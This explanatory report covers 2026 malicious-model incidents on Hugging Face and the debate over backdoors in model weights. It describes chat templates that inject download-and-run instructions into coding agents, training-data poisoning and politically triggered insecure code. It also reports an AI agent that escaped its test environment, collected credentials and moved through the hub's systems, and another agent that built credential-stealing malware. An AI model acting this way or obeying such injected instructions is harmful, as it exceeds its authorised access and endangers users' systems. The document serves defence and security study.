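| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Detection of unusual activity | Isolation of the system that processes datasets | Publishers' signatures on most models |
| Flaws in the diffusers library, public in May | A software update | The safeguard against custom code | A check at the moment the code loads |
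| Counterfeit Qwen2 models, September and October | An outside investigation | The hub's scanners, and removal of accounts | Checks on who had published the models |
| Credential-stealing uploads, 24 November | Safe loading defaults and removal the same day | Scanning of the second model | Limits on uploads from servers that load models |
| Poisoned GGUF files, November | An outside scan of templates and unused file space | Antivirus software and pickle scanners | Routine template checks |

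### Models that need permission to run code

Some models need code that ordinary loading software doesn't include, so their publishers supply it in Python files next to the weights. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run those files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which users are supposed to do only after reading the code.

The attacker behind the counterfeit Qwen2 models relied on people turning this setting on without reading anything. Pluto Security, which investigated them, found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency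 on the victim's server. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and the hub's automatic checks had not flagged it. The scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. Pluto Security discovered the first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

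Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but removing accounts does little to stop an attacker who can open new ones for free. Within days, another 19 repositories appeared. Hugging Face had blocked the main repository by the time Antipov's report came out on 31 October, but a copy under another account was still available.

A user who looked at the account name would have seen that it wasn't Alibaba's. If Alibaba had signed its models, a company could also have set its servers to reject any Qwen model without Alibaba's signature, which would have blocked the counterfeits. A sandbox would have helped against most versions, but the attacker later published one with a script that could break out of a container.

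The number of victims is unknown, because one server can download a model many times and a download doesn't prove that anyone ran it. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The company also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

Attackers can inflate download counts too. In May, a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face showed 244,000 downloads. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer thought the number might be artificial, and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository seemed to be automatically generated.

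In a smaller case in March, a malicious pickle file got through even though the hub scans specifically for dangerous pickle files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another fake Qwen2, a single small pickle file that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. It stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads. When the researchers found it, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished, so the absence of a warning did not mean the file was safe.

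### The uploads that safe defaults mostly blocked

Safe defaults worked better against the credential stealers that JFrog reported on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake Llama model with the same malicious program in several places. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's first test ran on its own machine and published the agent's keys.

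The program could start in three ways:

- **Custom Python code** ran only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.
- **Pickle files** could run it in older software, but PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block them by default.
- **The chat template** tried to run code on the computer. The template sandbox in Hugging Face's transformers library blocks this, but some servers process templates without a sandbox.

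Someone with up-to-date software and the standard settings was therefore safe from all three, whether or not a scanner recognised the files. Five hours later, the same account returned under another name with a model that had no weights and no pickle files. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The model relied on custom code and seemed to target one model-serving system.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nine of the 13 were tests and two were for storing stolen data, so only two posed as models.

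The program sent stolen passwords and keys to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A list of approved sites would not block this on a server that downloads models from Hugging Face, because the list would have to include that site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would prevent the theft even if the program ran.

### When the safeguard itself fails

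Even users who left trust_remote_code off could have been exposed through diffusers, Hugging Face's library for loading models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report from the security company Zafran, showed that a malicious repository could run code without the user's permission. The library is downloaded about 7 million times a month, so even a brief failure could affect many people.

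The faults all arose because the library checked a repository for custom code at one stage and loaded the code at a later one, so it could load code that had not been checked. The update moved the check to the point where the code loads.

Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released the corrected version, 0.38.0, on 30 April. Official records of the two flaws became public in May, and Zafran's full technical report followed on 27 July. Users who had updated before the report came out were already protected. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the flaws themselves and describe no real attack that used them.

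One flaw depended on the repository changing during the download, which pinning an exact version would have prevented. Pinning would not have stopped another flaw, because the malicious code could have been in the pinned version from the start.

The same safeguard had already failed in transformers, a library that many people use for language models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in June, that let a model run code even when organisations had followed Hugging Face's security advice. Zaban and Shani found that the code could also change after the user had approved it. When this happens, the library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway.

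These failures are a good reason to load an unfamiliar model in a sandbox even with custom code turned off, because a sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the loading software working correctly.

### Five poisoned models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title overstates the result because, as Düzgün notes, the hub counts downloads, not people. The scan also doesn't account for every malicious model on the hub, since its findings concern GGUF files with poisoned templates or hidden programs.

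An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program did nothing by itself, but the chat template included an instruction to begin every reply with a command. If a user ran that command, it would unpack and start the program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done. Unlike most backdoors in research, this one used a trigger that almost any user would type, perhaps because the added instruction never appears in the chat window.

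ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. There were several reasons:

- GGUF files contain no pickle instructions, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find.
- The timdedid templates were ordinary text with no malware in them. The script was on another website.
- Mir2k had put the program in a part of the file that loading software ignores, and had compressed one copy, which removed the patterns antivirus software looks for.

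File size may be another reason. In July, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* stated that the hub ran every file through a malware scanner. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, reports that by late November the documentation limited this to files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models had 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits each. If the limit applied, the hub's antivirus software did not scan that file.

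Malspark's scan found malicious models by reading 572,184 chat templates and checking whether GGUF files had extra data after the weights. Neither check requires running the model or knowing what the hidden program does. Malspark has published a tool, gguf-radar, that runs the same checks on a single file and can rebuild the file without the malicious parts, leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises people to read its code and run it in isolation.

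The safetensors format would have prevented half of the Mir2k attack, because safetensors loaders reject files with extra data at the end. It would not have stopped timdedid, since models in that format come with chat templates too. An agent whose sandbox blocked unfamiliar websites could not have downloaded the timdedid script, even if the model had followed the instruction. That sandbox would not have protected someone who copied the Mir2k command into a terminal on their own computer.

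### A model that changed after people had downloaded it

Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, and replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who inspected the templates before then would have found nothing wrong with them.

Version pinning would have kept the new template from anyone who had pinned an earlier version. An application that always fetched the latest version would have received the command without warning. But the pinned file still contained the Windows program, which a later command could have unpacked. Anyone who first pinned the model after 26 November would have kept the complete attack.

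A signature would not have helped either, because Mir2k was the real publisher of both versions.

Reports differ on when Hugging Face disabled the five models, mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün listed all five as online on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick confirmed this from Hugging Face's own data on 29 November. Hugging Face therefore disabled them on 27 or 28 November, within about two days of the template change but up to a week after the first upload. The download count had reached 2,807 by then, so the widely repeated figure of 2,428 is too low for the whole period.

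Disabling the models on one hub did not remove them elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads listed. It had a different name, but its hash matched the one Malspark had published. Hashes can therefore help with recalls, as supporters of signing argue, but only if other hubs check them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

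All of those attackers published malicious material under their own accounts. Someone who controlled the hub's systems might instead alter a trusted publisher's model. In July, intruders got into some of those systems.

The intruder was an AI agent driven by the OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment. It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the hub's servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that people host on the site). The company also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean.

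This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nothing changed. The statement covers public models and doesn't mention private ones. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruder may have had the access to make an unauthorised release, even though none was found. In a later timeline, Hugging Face described about 17,600 actions that it had been able to recover, so there may have been others.

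The intruder was inside for roughly two and a half days before being exposed by detection of unusual activity. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, and has closed the routes through which the dataset ran code.

Signatures could not have prevented the break-in, but they could have helped users check whether the intruder had altered a model's files. If a publisher had signed a model before uploading it, with a key that the hub didn't hold, a valid signature would have shown that the files were unaltered, even if the hub's records were incomplete. People who had saved a model's hashes before the break-in could make a similar check without a signature.

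A signature made by the hub would have been much weaker evidence. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues explain in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) that when a registry signs packages itself, users cannot detect malicious changes made while the registry was handling them. An intruder might change a file before the hub signs it, or take control of the signing system.

### Few models have useful signatures

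Most users could not have made this check, because fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used its manual signing system, and many of those signatures were unusable. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 20.2% of the signatures they examined on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java software, and 100% on Docker Hub, which has its own signing tools. Common problems include expired keys and public keys that can't be found.

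The two Hugging Face figures come from separate counts, but if they applied to the same models, fewer than one in 200 would have had a signature that a user could verify. Neither count includes signatures in the newer OMS format, so the current share may be higher.

Even a valid signature on Hugging Face may cover less than users expect, because it applies to an individual change to a repository, called a commit, and not to the finished model. A repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a change to the model's description may be signed while a change to its weights is not.

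Download tools mostly leave the check to the user, and a signature that nobody checks gives no protection.

Scanning is much more common than signing, at least on Hugging Face. The hub scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and accidentally published passwords. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file there with an updated version of ClamAV, an antivirus program. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, describe checks of more than 2.2 million public repositories against VirusTotal's database of known malware.

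These services should be good at catching reused malware, but they overlap heavily. The malicious files that got through in 2026 were mostly new code, ordinary text or data in unexpected places, and another search for known malware would have the same weakness. Reading templates and checking for extra data would help more, and Malspark, a single project, has done both for the whole hub.

### What official guidance asks for

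In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each part of an AI system came from and that nobody has altered it. They also recommend examining imported models in a separate, secure environment before using them. This would probably have exposed the counterfeit Qwen2 models, because they started mining as soon as someone loaded them.

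The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they release. Those hashes would have let users check models after the July break-in, if they were also available outside the hub. They would not have stopped Mir2k, who could have published correct hashes of malicious files.

The EU's AI Act is binding but less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to include measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components where appropriate. It does not require those measures to include signatures. Someone who downloads a model to run at home is largely outside its scope.

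Schorlemmer and colleagues' results suggest that advice alone will not lead many more publishers to sign. They found no effect on signing from new standards that recommended it or from news of major attacks. Registry rules did affect signing. Maven requires signatures and nearly all its packages have them, while signing fell on PyPI, a registry for Python software, after PyPI put less emphasis on it. A similar rule on Hugging Face would make it much easier to detect tampering with an honest publisher's model, but Mir2k could have complied by signing its own uploads.

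## How likely is a user to meet a backdoor hidden in the weights?

Nobody has a reliable estimate. The attackers behind the malicious models of 2026 used program code and chat templates, and there is no confirmed case of someone deliberately putting a harmful backdoor in the weights of a model people were using. People disagree about how reassuring this is.

### Who thinks the danger is urgent, and who has other priorities

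In *AI Integrity*, a US think tank report, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that the danger grows as more people rely on a few models. They imagine that in 2028 Chinese spies poison the training data of a leading coding agent. The agent then adds subtle flaws to American software, rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. The developer takes nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors are already feasible. They expect attackers to try harder as governments use AI more, and cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week.

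The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) adds that federal agencies handle huge numbers of documents from outside, any of which could carry a trigger, so an attacker would not need access to an agency's computers to set off the payload. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. The committee is partly concerned that a model's behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

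These are reasons to expect attacks, but neither of the real incidents that FDD describes involved a model's weights. One is BRICKSTORM, a Chinese backdoor in ordinary business software. The other is a collection of 824 malicious or unauthorised add-ons in a marketplace for AI agents. Both show that attackers are interested in such targets.

People express the opposing view more through their priorities than through direct arguments. Willison, for example, worries mainly about prompt injection. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls traditional security practices and malware scanning the "first line of defense" against malicious code in model files, and treats backdoors in weights as a separate, subtler problem. Neither dismisses backdoors, but there are good reasons to deal with the ordinary problems first. Attackers have already used malicious files against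 real users, and a poisoned template takes minutes to make. Models also write plenty of insecure code without an attacker's help.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different users in mind. A thief who wants passwords from strangers has little reason to train a backdoor when a malicious script would work. An intelligence service with one target might find the extra work worthwhile, because file scanners and template checks would miss the backdoor.

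### Which cases are confirmed

A confirmed case would have to meet four conditions: someone planted the behaviour on purpose, the behaviour is in the weights, people used the model for real work, and the payload could harm them. Each case that people cite fails at least one of them.

| Case | Deliberate | In the weights | In a model people used | Harmful to its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted for DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Yes | Reportedly | Yes | Not shown |
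| PoisonGPT | Yes | Yes | Uploaded as a demonstration | Potentially, through false answers |
| Neurons edited by Microsoft researchers, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, a demonstration | No |
| Poisoned GGUF files, 2026 | Yes | No | Downloaded | Yes, by design |
| DeepSeek-R1's less secure code, 2025 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Potentially |

The first comes closest. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that this text let users get past R1's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. The payload also gave users something they had asked for, rather than secretly harming them.

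It is also hard to show that the planted text made the difference, because the model was easy to jailbreak anyway. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that a later version of R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak.

Other reports don't clearly separate demonstrations from attacks. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, warns that hidden triggers have "already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model that gave false answers, which researchers uploaded to show that nobody would notice. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes another demonstration, from November 2026, in which Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by changing a few neurons.

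The word "backdoor" also causes confusion. *DeepSeek*, a warning from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), mentions an apparent hidden backdoor that links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. That backdoor was in DeepSeek's program code, so it is not evidence about the weights.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The last case in the table comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by CrowdStrike, a US security company. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 from its published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

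The team wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The model's standing instructions described it as an assistant that generates code, and the team added a few words about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions of these instructions, including one with nothing added, and ran every task five times with each, which produced 30,250 replies per model. Another language model scored the security of each program.

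R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the added words, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. None of these words was relevant to the tasks.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, relative to the 19% baseline. That is about 8 percentage points, or roughly 20 more vulnerable programs among the 250 written with that version of the instructions. Among 121 versions, a few would differ this much by chance, but the result is more convincing because several politically related terms had the same effect.

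The scoring is another source of doubt. The model that scored the code was 91% accurate on 85 replies that a person had also scored, but 85 replies are too few to show whether it scored code more harshly for some customers than for others.

A follow-up test, in which CrowdStrike put several of the sensitive terms into one request for a web application, produced more striking failures. R1 built a working site with accounts and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Similar requests for a football fan club's website produced some flaws, but much milder ones.

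R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer, but its output was a one-sentence refusal. Since there was no outside filter, CrowdStrike concludes that the refusals come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow them may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which may then have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

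### A trigger that nobody planted

An effect like this is plausible because a model uses the same weights for politics and for programming. If training changes how it responds to a name, the change need not be limited to political questions. Models also imitate the text they learned from, so a phrase that usually appeared near careless code could make them write more careless code. This may also explain the insecure login code that misled a Jane Street entrant.

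The size of the effect doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Microsoft's deliberately backdoored coding assistants wrote flawed code on about 91% of triggered prompts, compared with R1's 27%, but the spies in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario keep the rate low on purpose. Investigators would probably need DeepSeek's training data and records to find out.

An accidental backdoor also puts users at risk, because an intruder can use a hole in a control system whether or not anyone meant it to be there. With a deliberate backdoor, the attacker has the advantage of already knowing whom it affects and what to look for. However, the threat of being caught can't deter a publisher from releasing a model with an accidental backdoor they don't know about.

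CrowdStrike's figures also support people who worry more about ordinary insecure code. About 19 of every 27 vulnerable programs R1 wrote for the Tibetan control system would have been expected even without the added words, so removing the trigger effect would leave most of the flaws in place.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, rather than rely on general benchmarks. A company could run the same tasks with and without its own name, industry and location in the instructions. It would need hundreds of runs to detect a difference as small as R1's, and an automatic scanner to judge the code.

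### What 250 poisoned documents can do

An attacker might also reach users by poisoning an honest developer's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much of that data an attacker would have to control. Earlier studies had assumed the attacker would need a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

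The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so larger models got more data. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred weren't enough, but 250 planted a working backdoor at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

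When the trigger appeared, the model produced random text, which would be a nuisance but would not steal a password or weaken a program's security. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or get round safety rules.

Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful payload by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But fine-tuning data is usually harder for an outsider to tamper with than the public web.

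The result leaves several steps between a poisoned web page and a harmed user:

- The team did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened one.
- More complicated payloads, such as an agent that misuses its tools in certain situations, might need more documents.
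- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of R1's size.

Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They also cite an experiment on 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. This result makes their extrapolation reasonable, but Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models.

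Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. In its view, attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any documents into the training data, rather than the number needed. This advantage applies to developers, not to people who download the finished model.

### Did governments look for backdoors?

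The US government has asked for such a search. President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to evaluate rivals' AI for security problems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same task among the centre's duties.

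Its published evaluations of Chinese models have mostly measured other things.

| Models | Published | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks and Chinese government narratives |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability and cost |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests |
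| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, and safeguards against misuse |

The summary of the first evaluation mentions no search for backdoors. Neither CAISI (2026), on DeepSeek V4 Pro, nor CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute, doesn't describe one either.

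CAISI's hijacking tests measure whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in an email, calendar event or document. They don't check the model for backdoors. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than leading US models, while none of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. A backdoored model could do as well as GLM-5.2, because its trigger is unlikely to be in any of the test documents.

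CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it had the access needed to test for backdoors. The obstacle may have been the lack of an established method. MeriTalk reports that CAISI, in a request for information, named backdoor attacks among the risks to AI agents and asked companies how they measure and improve agents' security.

### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

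Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a probability q that at least one harmful weight backdoor is already in use. Let c be the chance that, if so, the public would have a confirmed case by now. After learning that there is none, the probability should fall to:

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

If q is 50% and c is 90%, the probability falls to about 9%, so the lack of confirmed cases would be very reassuring. But to confirm a backdoor, someone has to examine the right model, use a method that can find that kind of backdoor, show that it was deliberate, and publish the result. If each of these four steps had an even chance of happening, c would be about 6%, and the probability would only fall from 50% to about 48%. These numbers are illustrative, but each step is a real obstacle.

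Few people examine weights. Even Malspark's scan of all of Hugging Face, which Düzgün reported, could not have revealed a learned behaviour. Backdoor scanners miss some kinds of trigger and payload, and are largely untested on the biggest models. The third step is also hard. CrowdStrike found a repeatable effect in R1 but couldn't say why it was there. Governments may know of cases they choose not to publish, and the House committee's report has a classified annex.

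Ordinary malware is much easier to confirm than a backdoor in a model's weights. A hidden mining program uses up the processor, a credential stealer contacts a strange server, and investigators can take either program apart. When a model writes a flawed login function, the flaw is usually a mistake, so a deliberate one is hard to recognise. Counts of known cases therefore exaggerate how much more common malware is than weight backdoors.

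Even so, someone who downloads a popular model is probably much more likely to encounter accidental flaws in its code than a planted backdoor, and a deliberate attack is more likely to use malicious files than a backdoor in the weights. The absence of known cases is weakest as evidence against attacks on a single target, because the attacker could choose a trigger that appears only in the target's own documents, and no other user would see the payload.
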